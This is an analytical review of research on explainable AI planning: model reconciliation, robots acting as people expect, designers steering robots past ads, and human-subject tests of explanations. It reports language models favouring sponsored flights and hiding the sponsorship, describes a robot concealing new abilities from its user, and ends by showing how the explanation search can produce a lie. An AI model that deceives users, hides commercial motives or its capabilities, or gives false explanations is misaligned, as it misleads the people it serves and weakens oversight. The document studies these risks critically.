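Sometimes the system can't do what the person expects. The driver's route over the closed bridge is impossible, and Fetch can't safely skip the tuck. The system can then choose the workable plan closest to what the person expects, but that plan may still look odd or be very inefficient.

Another option is to change the surroundings. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, customers in a restaurant expect a robot waiter to pass between two tables, but it can only go round them. The owner could put up barriers showing that the gap is closed, so that customers expect the detour. Under the costs they assumed, the barriers weren't worth installing for a single visit, but they were when the robot would serve the customers up to ten times. This does change M^H, because customers learn from the barriers where the robot can go.

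When a system can't act as people expect, it has to explain why. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a robot that has to take a photograph inside a damaged building. Its commander has an old map and expects it to take a route that rubble now blocks. The robot could clear some other rubble and take the route closest to the expected one. This is slow, and the robot would still have to explain that the expected route is blocked, but the commander needs no other update. The best route uses a passage that opened when a wall collapsed, but it needs three updates, because the commander also has to learn about two new openings.

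### Choosing the plan and the explanation together

The robot's choice is an example of a more general problem. Model reconciliation fixes the plan first and then looks for the shortest explanation, whereas Chakraborti and colleagues choose the two together. The plan has to work in M^R, and it has to be optimal in the person's model after the explanation E. Among the pairs that meet both conditions, the system picks the one with the lowest

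|E| + α × |C(π, M^R) − C\*(M^R)|

|E| is the number of updates, and the second part is how much more the plan costs than the system's best plan. The weight α sets how many updates the system will give to save one unit of cost. If α is zero, cost doesn't matter and the system picks whichever plan needs the least explanation. If α is high enough, it always picks its own best plan and explains it in as few updates as possible.

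The method searches through possible versions of the person's model, as in ordinary model reconciliation, and finds the best plan in each. It stops when it reaches a model whose best plan is also optimal for the system. A single search covers all values of α, because the system can keep the candidates and rescore them. The method is slow, taking between 53 seconds and an hour and a half on six test problems with ten differences between the models.

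In a mock search-and-rescue study, Chakraborti and colleagues recorded how many updates different plans needed and how much they cost the robot. On average, the robot's best plan needed 2.5 updates and cost 5.5. A "balanced" plan needed 1 update and cost 8.5, and a fully explicable plan needed none and cost 16. Taking 5.5 as the lowest possible cost, the formula gives these scores:

| Plan | Score | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 |
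|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable | 10.5α | **1.05** | 3.15 | 10.5 |
| Balanced | 1 + 3α | 1.3 | **1.9** | 4 |
| Robot's best | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |

The explicable plan is the best choice when α is below about 0.13, the point at which it scores the same as the balanced plan (10.5α = 1 + 3α). The balanced plan is the best choice from there up to α = 0.5, where it scores the same as the robot's best plan (1 + 3α = 2.5). Above 0.5, the robot's best plan is the best choice.

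The first update lowers the cost by 7.5 units, while each further update lowers it by only 2. The averages behind these figures come from 124 cases of the robot's best plan, 25 balanced plans and 40 explicable ones, on different maps, so they only illustrate the trade-off. On any particular map, the switches could happen at quite different weights.

The formula also counts only the system's costs. It leaves out the effort a person spends checking an explicable plan, even though participants asked for an explanation of such plans about a third of the time. In a later version, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest including how hard an explanation is to understand in its cost. They also add a penalty for how odd the plan still looks after the explanation, so the plan no longer has to be optimal in the person's model.

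Their version also allows for actions that inform people as a side effect. A robot can demonstrate a new skill instead of describing it first. A commander who watches the robot drive through a corridor no longer needs to hear that the corridor is clear.

### What the person doesn't learn

An explicable plan leaves M^H unchanged, including any errors in it. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with a Mars rover whose software update lets it carry all its samples at once. A Martian who has been spying on it still thinks it is an older, very cautious rover that must collect and report soil and rock samples before it takes a picture. Once in position, the rover could take the picture with one action, but it performs six to match the Martian's expectations.

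The Martian can predict every one of those actions and sees nothing wrong with them, so the rover looks transparent. But five of the six actions waste time, so the Martian misjudges the quality of the plan and also learns nothing about what the rover can now do. The predictions will fail once the rover stops acting like its older self, perhaps in an emergency, when a surprise does the most harm.

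Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot could use this after an update, revealing its new abilities a few at a time and otherwise behaving as before, so as not to alarm its user. That seems reasonable if the user eventually finds out, but the formula doesn't require that. With a low α, the robot could hide an ability indefinitely.

Behaviour can match an observer's expectations even when the observer is wrong about the goal, because the same plan may serve both the expected goal and the real one. If the app's real goal is to save fuel, the route that uses the least may also be the one the driver expects. The driver then has no reason to ask about it and continues to think the app is choosing the fastest route. Legible behaviour is better here because it gives the observer evidence about the goal. However, a system that can calculate how to make its goal easy to infer can use the same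 calculation to disguise it.

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved how well people and a robot worked together and raised people's trust and comfort. These are real benefits, but higher trust doesn't show that people understand the robot better. If the rover behaved as if it still had its old limits, people could trust it more without learning that those limits had changed.

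In fast work, a wrong M^H may be acceptable. Someone working beside a robot arm needs to know where it will be in the next second and has no time for an explanation of its other options. A robot in a collapsed building may have too little bandwidth to explain much.

A similar argument supports acting as expected in routine work. Homes and factories often have a settled way of doing things, so the system can know what people expect, and their false beliefs about abilities it never uses may do no harm. But repetition also favours explaining, because an explicable plan is less efficient every time it is used, while one explanation may be enough. If the rescue robot repeated the same task ten times and its commander remembered the explanation, the explicable plan would be best only below α ≈ 0.013, a tenth of the earlier figure. People also get used to a robot's quirks, which further reduces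 the need to hide them. The case for acting as expected is therefore strongest when the work is too fast for explanations and the false belief is harmless, and weaker when the work is merely routine.

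## Explaining the designer's goals as well as the system's

A driver who asks a navigation app why it chose a route may still not learn whose goals the route serves. Caglar and colleagues argue that ordinary explanations, including model reconciliation, all leave this gap. Such explanations cover why a plan is best in the current situation, but not whether someone arranged the situation to make that plan best.

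In their example, a robot has to reach a flag in as few steps as possible, and a human operator approves or changes its route. The designer wants the robot, and therefore the operator, to pass some advertisements. The designer sets the robot down facing left, towards the route with the ads, and places boxes that leave the most direct route too narrow for it. The robot then recommends the ad route because no other route takes fewer steps. The explanation "The robot is too wide for the gap" is true, but it leaves out that the designer made the gap narrow.

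*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) makes the same argument about chatbots, whose answers can be accurate and balanced but still steer people towards whatever earns the company money. In design research, Crilly's *Do Users Know What Designers Are Up To?* distinguishes between responding to a product in a certain way and recognizing that someone designed it to get that response.

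### The environment design problem

Caglar and colleagues describe the designer's side of this as an *environment design problem*. It consists of a start state, the robot's actions, the goals that users might give the robot, the designer's own goal G_D, and the designer's actions, such as turning the robot or placing a box. The designer's actions change only the start state. A solution is a sequence of them that leads to a new start state I_D, in which

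for every goal a user might set, every optimal plan from I_D also achieves G_D

The second "every" is a strict requirement. If one equally short route avoids the ads, the design fails because the robot might take that route. The problem is a special case of mechanism design, the branch of game theory that studies how to set up a situation so that independent players produce the result the organizer wants.

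Sreedharan and colleagues define a more general version, in which the designer chooses from a list of possible changes, each with a cost, to minimize some measure. If the measure is how odd the robot looks to people, the result is something like the restaurant barriers that lead customers to expect a detour. So designers can use the same mathematics to make a robot easier to understand or to show people ads through it.

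### An explanation in three parts

A *robot-designer explanation* contains two sets of true updates to the human's model and one imagined change:

- E₁ makes the robot's plan optimal in the human's model, as in ordinary model reconciliation.
- E₂ keeps it optimal and ensures that every optimal plan also achieves G_D.
- E₃ changes something the designer controls, after which at least one optimal plan would not achieve G_D.

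Suppose the narrow route takes six steps and the other two take eight each. The ad route starts to the left and the ad-free route to the right. The robot faces left, so it needs two quarter turns, each taking one step, before it can set off to the right. The operator doesn't know that the robot is too wide for the gap, and thinks turning takes no steps.

| What the operator has heard | Narrow route | Ad route | Ad-free route | Best in the operator's model |
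|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 8 | 8 | Narrow route |
| E₁: the robot is too wide for the gap | Impossible | 8 | 8 | Either of the others |
| E₂: each quarter turn costs a step | Impossible | 8 | 10 | Ad route |
| E₃: imagine that the robot had faced right | Impossible | 10 | 8 | Ad-free route |

E₁ shows the operator that the robot's plan is as good as any other, and an ordinary explanation would include only this. E₂ shows that the robot was bound to pass the ads. E₃ shows that it would have avoided them if the designer had placed it facing the other way.

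The first two parts always exist if the designer has solved the design problem, because in the worst case the explainer can tell the operator everything in M^R. The third part may not exist. The only road to the flag might run past the ads, so the designer had nothing to arrange, or the designer might control nothing that affects the route.

A missing third part could therefore count in the designer's favor, since it suggests that the ads would have been on the route anyway. It could also mean that the explainer's list of what the designer controls is incomplete. If the explainer doesn't know that the designer placed the boxes and chose which way the robot faces, the search in this example finds no E₃, and the designer looks innocent.

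### Searching for all three parts

Like the search for a minimally complete explanation, the algorithm tries smaller explanations before larger ones. At each step it adds a difference between M^R and M^H to E₁ or E₂. Once E₁ and E₂ pass their tests, it also tries changes to the facts under the designer's control as E₃. It returns the first combination that passes all three tests, or only E₁ and E₂ if no E₃ exists.

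This takes much longer than finding a minimally complete explanation, which needs only E₁. Each difference can go into E₁, into E₂ or into neither, so ten differences allow 59,049 combinations instead of 1,024, not counting any imagined changes. The test for E₂ is also harder, because the algorithm has to rule out every optimal plan that misses the designer's goal.

Caglar and colleagues compared minimally complete explanations with robot-designer explanations on 20 standard planning problems, with three versions of the human's model for each. A minimally complete explanation took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds on average. A robot-designer explanation took between 8 and 76 seconds, and more than 15 seconds on 18 of the 20 problems. The researchers consider this fast enough to be useful. That seems right for someone reviewing a system's advice afterwards, but not for a driver at a junction.

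The explanations were short, averaging two to three updates. The second part, E₂, was empty every time, because once the robot's plan made sense, every optimal plan already served the designer's goal. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the method works when people need E₂.

### What 120 people did

Caglar and colleagues then tested such explanations on 120 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each participant helped six robots reach a flag safely. Each robot recommended a route with ads, which the participant could accept or reject for another. In three scenarios, the only alternative was an ad-free route. The other three also had a route that looked shorter but the robot couldn't complete.

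The researchers acted as the designer and assumed that participants would want to avoid the ads, since the pay was fixed and each ad made the following video three or four seconds longer. One group of 40 got no explanation. A second group read an explanation of the robot's choice, for example that the robot was too wide for a gap and that its path was "one of the shortest possible paths to the goal". The third also read that the designer wanted the robot to pass the ads, and what the designer had done to achieve this.

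| | No explanation | Robot explanations | Robot and designer explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Trust in the designer (0 to 1) | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Two routes: chose the ad-free one | In between | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Three routes: chose the ad-free one | In between | 35.0% | 9.2% |
| Three routes: chose the impossible one | 45.8% | 24.2% | 30.9% |

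People who knew the designer had steered the robot past the ads trusted the designer most and avoided the ads least. The two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with them.

The evidence for the differences in trust is weaker than it looks. With 40 people per group and a standard deviation of about 0.24, a gap of 0.06 would not normally be significant. The reported p-value below 0.03 probably comes from treating several answers by the same person as independent. The gap of 0.12 between designer explanations and no explanation is more reliable. But the difference in route choices would be significant even if each person's three choices counted as one.

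The questionnaire's measure of "trust" also includes predictability, which is not the same thing. One question, quoted in *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025), the doctoral thesis that includes this study, asks how far the designer's choices "can be predicted from moment to moment". Someone who has read six times that the designer wants ads on the route should answer that they can, whatever they think of the designer. The designer-explanation group scored higher on this question, which is a gain in transparency. But the group also scored higher when asked directly how much they trusted the designer, so predictability doesn't explain the whole difference.

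Participants read simpler explanations than the formal ones. These named the designer's goal and methods but didn't show that every shortest route passed the ads, or what the robot would have done if the designer had changed nothing. One participant who saw only robot explanations asked why the robot chose the ads "when the distance was the same for both paths", which is the question E₂ is meant to answer.

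### Why did they take the ad route?

Caglar and colleagues think the explanations worked so well that participants understood the designer's goal and tried to help. Participants' comments support only the claim that they understood the goal. People who had read about the designer often mentioned that the designer wanted to show ads, whereas those who had read only about the robot rarely mentioned the ads and were usually puzzled by them when they did.

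The evidence of understanding has limits, though. In the scenarios with three routes, people in the designer-explanation group chose a route that the robot couldn't complete almost a third of the time, even though the text said why it couldn't. Choosing that route didn't help anyone, including the designer.

Caglar and colleagues also blame weak incentives, and the ads certainly took little time. If each ad route had three ads, avoiding all of them would have saved about a minute in a study that took 18 minutes on average. But all three groups had the same incentive to avoid the ads, and the people given robot explanations did so more than half the time when they had two routes to choose from. Weak incentives can explain why people were willing to go along with what the designer wanted, but not why learning the designer's goal led them to do it.

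The results here don't fit the simplest version of another possibility, that any explanation persuades people, even an empty one. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues set out to test this idea in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using explanations that contained no information. In the present case, the robot explanations also defended the recommended route, yet people who read them rejected it more often than people who read no explanation. The designer group may still have accepted the route because it had more to read.

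I find the third possibility the most convincing:

 participants took the designer's goal as part of their instructions. One wrote that "it was the designer's wish that the robot passed the ads", and that ignoring it might mean "failing the brief". Another couldn't tell whether the task was to avoid the ads or to see them. Nobody had told them that the designer's interests might conflict with their own.

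People also tend to read a designed object as a message from someone helpful. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) had 60 people place identical-looking keys on trays in a simulated room, and asked 50 others which door each key opened. In one room, the key lay equally far from both doors. People favoured door 2, reasoning that a helpful designer would have put a key for door 1 further to the left. A model based on the assumption of a helpful designer matched such judgments slightly better than one based on distance alone (correlations of 0.95 and 0.91). Ying and colleagues had told people that the designer was helping them. If Caglar's participants assumed the same without being told, they may have taken the boxes and ads as hints about where to go.

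*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* compared 2,254 Prolific participants, some of whom learned their study's hypothesis, and found no evidence that knowing it changed their behaviour. This is some evidence against the idea that people took the ad route to please the researchers. It is weaker evidence against a misunderstanding, because a goal stated in the middle of a task can look like an order, whereas a hypothesis is only what researchers expect.

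A disclosed interest can also seem like a request for a favour, which Sah, Loewenstein and Cain call the "panhandler effect" in *The Burden of Disclosure*. In their first experiment, people chose between two prize lotteries, one of which almost everyone preferred. Some advisers won a prize only if the other person chose the worse lottery. 42% of people chose it when these advisers kept quiet about their interest, and 76% did when they disclosed it. These choices resemble those in the robot study, but here disclosure lowered trust in the advice, and the pressure was weaker when people could decide in private. In the robot study, trust rose, and people took part online with no designer watching. A felt obligation to the designer therefore explains at most part of the robot study's results.

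### An experiment that would separate these readings

A follow-up study could keep the robot-explanation and designer-explanation groups and add two variations. The table shows what each variation should do to the gap between the two groups in how often people choose the ad-free route.

| Variation | If people wanted to help | If they took the goal as a brief | If extra text persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
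| Tell everyone that passing the ads is not part of the task | Gap stays | Gap closes | Gap stays |
| Replace the designer's goal with irrelevant text of the same length | Gap closes | Gap closes | Gap stays |

A bonus for every second saved would then show how much people would give up for the designer. Caglar and colleagues themselves propose paying people to finish faster. The study could also deliberately push participants towards what the researchers supposedly want and measure how far their behaviour moves, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) do in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. Their bounds on this effect averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 standard tasks, compared with a gap of about 0.8 in the robot study's two-route scenarios.

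Participants should also see a new map and say which route the designer would want and which would be quickest for them. Their answers would measure understanding without relying on trust or on the route they eventually choose.

### When people choose for themselves

In the closest later test, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

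| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuading people to pick them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuading people while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

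The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Knowing that the chatbot was being used to sell something barely protected people, but it didn't make them more compliant, whereas it apparently did in the robot study. This fits the idea that the robot study's participants were following a brief, since people choosing a book for themselves are unlikely to think their task is to please the sponsor. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and a randomly sponsored book may be as good as any other.

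The warning also left out the counterfactual. People learned that the chatbot would promote some books, but not which book it would have recommended without sponsorship. Including this third part might have made the explanation more effective, but neither study tested that.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a finding by Farmer and Harding that clear signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products recommended by AI, compared with products recommended by humans.

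### Who could explain the designer?

A designer who benefits from a hidden goal has little reason to reveal it. Caglar and colleagues therefore say that the designer, or a system the designer built or approved, can rarely be an objective explainer. They envision the user running an outside program to make sense of a system's advice after receiving it.

Tests of chatbots support their caution. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 language models that their company earned commission from certain airlines and suggested that they favour those airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. A model can also resist its designer's incentive fairly well and still not tell the user that the incentive exists. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight only 28% of the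 time, one of the lowest rates among the leading models, but in a separate test it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89% of the time.

An outside explainer has another advantage. Sah and colleagues found that people felt less pressure to follow biased advice when someone other than the adviser told them about the conflict of interest.

But an outsider has to guess what the designer wanted, and may have only the robot's behaviour and surroundings to go on. Inverse reward design, by contrast, starts from a reward function that the designer wrote. Someone has to guess the designer's goal for Caglar and colleagues' algorithm, giving it one possible goal and a list of the facts the designer could influence.

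A wrong guess about the designer's goal can produce a convincing explanation. For their 20 planning problems, Caglar and colleagues picked each designer goal at random from the facts that the robot's plan made true, and the algorithm still found complete explanations. If every short route to the flag passes both the ads and a potted plant, and turning the robot round would avoid both, the same three-part explanation works for a designer who wanted the robot to pass the plant. The explanation shows that an arrangement serves a goal, but not that anyone had that goal. The explainer would need other evidence to support a claim about intent, such as who pays the designer, or whether the same goal fits many different arrangements.

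Caglar's thesis could help with this. It treats explanation as one case of reasoning about models, in which a program searches for changes to a model that would make a given plan valid or sensible, instead of searching for the best plan in a fixed model. Many changes usually qualify, so one chapter tests whether language models can pick out the more plausible ones. An outside explainer would need similar judgment to choose between the ads and the potted plant.

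Another chapter combines an explanation with a list of changes that would make the system do what the user expected. In its example, a robot takes a long route because a door is locked and a corridor is dark. It explains that it can't open locked doors or move in the dark, and adds that it could take the expected route if someone unlocked the door and switched on the lights. In a study with 90 people, the combined explanation and its two parts differed significantly in how clear and actionable people found them, but not in how much people trusted the robot.

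The thesis doesn't combine these explanations with the ones about designers, though they would complement each other. The operator in the ad example could learn that the designer had set the robot down facing left, and that turning it round before it starts would make the ad-free route the shortest.

Users can already do something similar with chatbots by asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. They don't have to know who the sponsor is. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that this prompt, the best of several tested, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero on two OpenAI models.

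## Tests of reconciliation with people

It is hard to tell whether an explanation has corrected someone's understanding of a system, and most tests of model reconciliation use simulated people whose beliefs the researchers wrote. In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues ran what were, to their knowledge, the first tests of these explanations on real people. Sarwar still cites those tests as evidence that the approach works.

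Both of their studies use the familiar rescue scenario, with a robot inside a damaged building and a commander outside with an outdated map.

### Playing the robot

In the first study, students played the robot. Each saw the true map, with a plan drawn on it, next to the teammate's outdated map. They had to mark changes on the outdated map that would convince the teammate that the plan worked and that no other plan was better. Each student explained 12 plans. The researchers gave twelve students only these instructions and asked ten others to use as little information as possible as well.

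The first group mostly marked every difference between the two maps. The second group mostly gave minimally complete explanations, the smallest sets of changes that make the plan the best one. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the first group left out so little because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

The study shows that people can find a minimal explanation on a small map without an algorithm. It is weaker evidence that people naturally explain plans by correcting each other's models, because the researchers told everyone to explain by marking the map. The extra instruction to the second group also nearly defines a minimally complete explanation. Many students added written comments anyway, and they agreed more readily that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient.

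Some of the students' explanations didn't fit any of the formal types. Some of these compared the plan's cost with that of other routes, or argued against one route that the teammate would probably expect. Others left out changes that the teammate could infer once the robot had carried out the plan.

### Judging the robot's plans

In the second study, 27 people played the commander in a game with the same 12 maps. For each map, they saw the robot's plan and had to decide whether it was the best possible or just workable. They could first buy an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or they could pass.

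Participants earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation. The researchers warned them of a 400-point penalty for accepting a plan that couldn't work, although the game contained no such plans. Everyone received $10, and high scorers could earn up to $10 more.

Most people who bought an explanation then judged the plan correctly. But whenever the explanation was complete, the correct answer was that the plan was the best one, so someone who trusted the robot would have been right every time without following the explanation.

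A few maps provide better evidence. On these maps, a plan patch explanation, which covers only the actions in the plan, couldn't prove that the plan was the best. The researchers counted "workable" as the correct answer there, and participants generally chose it, even though the robot's plan was the best. The participants seem to have judged the plan by what the explanation supported.

About a third of the time, people bought an explanation for a plan that was already the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the caution that the scoring encouraged and to the effort of checking a route. The scoring could explain much of it. Suppose a player has a chance *p* of being right without help, and an explanation would make them certain. Buying one then gives a higher expected score if

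70*p* − 20 < 45

which is true whenever *p* is below about 93%. The purchases therefore don't show that people found these plans odd. The explanation they received was empty, with no changes to the map, and this may have wrongly suggested that their map was accurate.

Players seemed to fall into two groups, one of which bought explanations much more often than the other. A system that balances plan cost against explanation length would therefore need a different setting for each person.

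The game measured one part of transparency, the ability to judge a plan's quality. Players did not have to predict what the robot would do on a new map, and they already knew its goal. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so trust may have grown simply because players saw that the robot's plans always worked. The reported counts for the different kinds of plan add up to 447, but 27 people with 12 maps each make only 324 cases.

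### A robot that notices a false belief

The robot in the map game had an exact copy of the commander's map. A more realistic robot would have to infer the person's beliefs during the interaction. *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this that combines Bayesian inference about a person's beliefs and desires with reinforcement learning.

In one simulated task, a person and a robot tidy away a ball and a teddy bear. The person sees where the toys are, but then fog covers the room and the toys swap places. The robot asks whether to start with the object on the left or the one on the right. Someone who wants the ball first will send the robot to the teddy bear.

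The researchers divided 110 people among four versions of the robot:

| What the robot considers | What it does |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | Goes where the person chose, reports the swap, and asks whether to take this toy or go to the other place |
| Beliefs only | Goes to the first toy, reports the swap and takes the toy |
| Desires only | Goes where the person chose and says it is taking the object they suggested |
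| Neither | Goes to the place the person didn't choose and says it is taking the object |

Afterwards, people rated on seven-point scales how well they had understood the robot's actions, how well they could predict its next move, and how closely its behavior had matched their expectations. The researchers combined these ratings, weighted almost equally, into a transparency score. Each of the two robots that reported the swap scored significantly higher than each of the two that didn't. Considering desires as well as beliefs made no significant difference to the score. On the prediction question alone, the only significant difference was between the robot that considered both and the robot that considered neither.

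The higher scores may have little to do with theory of mind. Only two of the four robots gave people useful news. A robot that announced every change in the room, without tracking anyone's beliefs, might have scored just as well. A fairer test would include such a robot, as well as some people who had seen the swap and so didn't need to hear about it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that their robot reduces false beliefs and improves collaboration, but their evidence from people consists of ratings. Participants rated the robot that considered both beliefs and desires as more competent and better at understanding them than either of the robots that didn't mention the swap. Nobody had to predict the robot's next move or say where the ball was after hearing the robot's report. Asking where the ball was would have directly tested whether the false belief had gone. That belief was about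 the toys, so the robot's estimate of it was a user model, not an estimate of M^H.

People's ratings of transparency and trust didn't rise together. The researchers had expected people to trust the most transparent robot most, but the robot that considered only beliefs received the highest trust ratings. The only significant difference in trust was between that robot and the one that considered neither.

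### Does a conversational explanation help?

The toy robot's messages were scripted, but a language model can fit an explanation to whatever a person asks. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues tested whether this helps in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026). They asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon by choosing from 19 activities that wouldn't all fit. Each activity was worth points, and a higher total earned a larger bonus. For example, if a sports match is worth three points, cooking dinner two and shopping one, and the match clashes with dinner, the best choice is the match and shopping. The real task had 224 such conflicts.

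Planning software worked out which activities clashed and what people would have to give up. One group chose questions from a fixed list and received template answers. The other group could type questions or click on suggested ones, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated between the participants and the software.

| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65 | 66 |
| Average score (out of 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
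| Reached the highest possible score | 9 | 10 |
| Average time | 14.0 min | 13.9 min |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

People rated the language-model version of the explanations as significantly more helpful, but their plans were hardly any better. Scores varied so much within each group that the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 1.8, so it remains unclear whether these explanations actually helped more.

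In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a promising sign for people who make full use of the system. Alternatively, more motivated people may have both asked more questions and planned better, although that should have produced a similar pattern in the template group.

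The scores measure whether people could tell better plans from worse ones. The explanations covered conflicts between goals, not differences between two models, so the results are more relevant to how to deliver a reconciling explanation than to what it should contain. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the language model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, but they didn't check whether its summaries of the answers were accurate.

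### Asking people to predict and diagnose

Prediction is the easiest part of transparency to test, because the agent's next action shows whether the prediction was right. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move in a simulated rescue, first without an explanation and then with one. A language model wrote some of the explanations from a decision tree that imitated the agent, and others from samples of the agent's past behaviour. Participants also saw explanations by a human expert and a plain-text version of the tree.

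The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the tree-based explanations as with no explanation, and about 14 times as high as with the explanations based on past behaviour. These figures suggest that people predicted worse with explanations based on past behaviour than with none. Yet when people compared those explanations directly with the tree-based ones, they showed no significant preference. They preferred the human expert's explanations to the tree-based ones, although they predicted about equally well with both. Asking people which explanation they find more helpful is therefore a poor way to find out which one helps them predict.

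Another way to test understanding is to have people find out why an agent failed. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a video game. It failed because the researchers had moved, blocked or removed something. Everyone saw four snapshots of each attempt. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of the scene the agent would have needed to act correctly. This is close to model reconciliation, because the picture shows what the agent expected and the viewer can compare it with the real scene.

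| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

Guessing would have been right about 6% of the time, so the pictures helped people diagnose the failures. This is mostly a matter of judging quality, since it requires knowing what went wrong and why. People who saw the pictures also trusted the agent more, even though they watched it fail four times. Knowing when an agent will fail is a good reason to rely on it in other situations, but it doesn't justify trusting it more in general.

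### How the measures compare

| Study | People | What they had to do | Part of transparency measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues, first study | 22 | Explain plans to a teammate | None, since it tested the explainers |
| Chakraborti and colleagues, second study | 27 | Decide whether a plan was the best one | Judging quality |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | 110 | Rate their own understanding of a robot | Predicting behaviour, by self-report |
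| Fouilhé and colleagues | 131 | Find a high-scoring plan | Judging quality |
| Zhang and colleagues | 29 | Predict an agent's next action | Predicting behaviour |
| *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* | 70 | Find the cause of a failure | Judging quality |

None of these studies tested whether people knew what goals had produced the behaviour and whose goals they were. The 120-person study by Caglar and colleagues told some participants about the designer's goal, but mainly measured trust and choice of route. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends asking people to predict an agent's goal as well as its next action. It warns that sub-goals are harder to test, because there is no known objective way to establish an agent's "true" sub-goal. Asking people whose goal the agent is pursuing would go beyond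 what the paper recommends.

Other recent studies use designs that would make tests of reconciliation more convincing. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), people take a six-question test on a recommender system and rate their own understanding before and after it, so the researchers can compare what people know with what they think they know. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people can't look up answers in the system during the test, so they have to rely on what they learned from it. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) tests people on a model that predicts demand for bicycles. The questions are about how the model behaves, so common sense about cycling isn't enough. People also have to identify where the model performs badly.

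These tests still need a correct account of the system to mark the answers against. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of theory of mind in robots, including the one by Angelopoulos and colleagues. None had examined whether the explanations matched the robot's internal reasoning. The review's standards were lenient. It counted any study with at least 100 participants as having tested whether its explanations were consistent, and only two of the eight had that many.

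### What nobody has tested yet

Even the larger samples are small once researchers divide them into groups. The toy experiment had 110 participants, or fewer than 30 per robot on average, which is too few to detect modest differences. The participants were also unusual, because nearly three quarters had experience with robots.

The toy experiment also took only about ten minutes and the family-planning study about half an hour, so neither can show whether people remember an explanation or apply it to later plans. Chakraborti and colleagues left minimally monotonic explanations out of their studies, although these are meant for people who keep learning about the system. The stakes were also low, since a bad decision in the map game or the family-planning task cost at most a small bonus, while a commander who misjudges a real rescue plan may lose the robot or a victim.

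The most important gap for model reconciliation is the lack of tests in which the system is wrong about M^H, the person's model. Besch and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot knows this model, because nobody wants to spell out everything they believe. Their own system avoids the assumption, and they suggest a user study to test whether people find its explanations helpful and whether trust and teamwork improve.

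The map game could test what happens when M^H is wrong. Some players would get a different map from the one the robot thinks they have, and some of the robot's plans would be poor. Suppose the robot plans to use the east corridor and believes the player's map shows it as blocked, so it explains that the corridor is clear. The player's map already shows the corridor as clear, but it also shows a shorter route through the west corridor, which has collapsed. The explanation gives this player no reason to prefer the robot's plan, so a player who still calls it the best one is relying on trust in the robot.

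## When an explanation changes beliefs without informing

The robot in that example at least tells the player something true. With just one small change, the method that finds true explanations can also find false ones.

### How the same search finds a lie

The change is to drop the rule that every update must agree with M^R. Nothing else in the search depends on the updates being true.

Suppose the river road takes four minutes to reach the riverbank, where a driver can cross by bridge (eight minutes), ferry (ten) or tunnel (twelve). The ring road takes twenty minutes. All three crossings are shut today, and the driver doesn't know about any of the closures.

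| What the app tells the driver | True? | Best route in the driver's model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Bridge | 12 min |
| The bridge is shut | Yes | Ferry | 14 min |
| The bridge and the ferry are shut | Yes | Tunnel | 16 min |
| All three are shut | Yes | Ring road | 20 min |
| The river road is shut | No | Ring road | 20 min |

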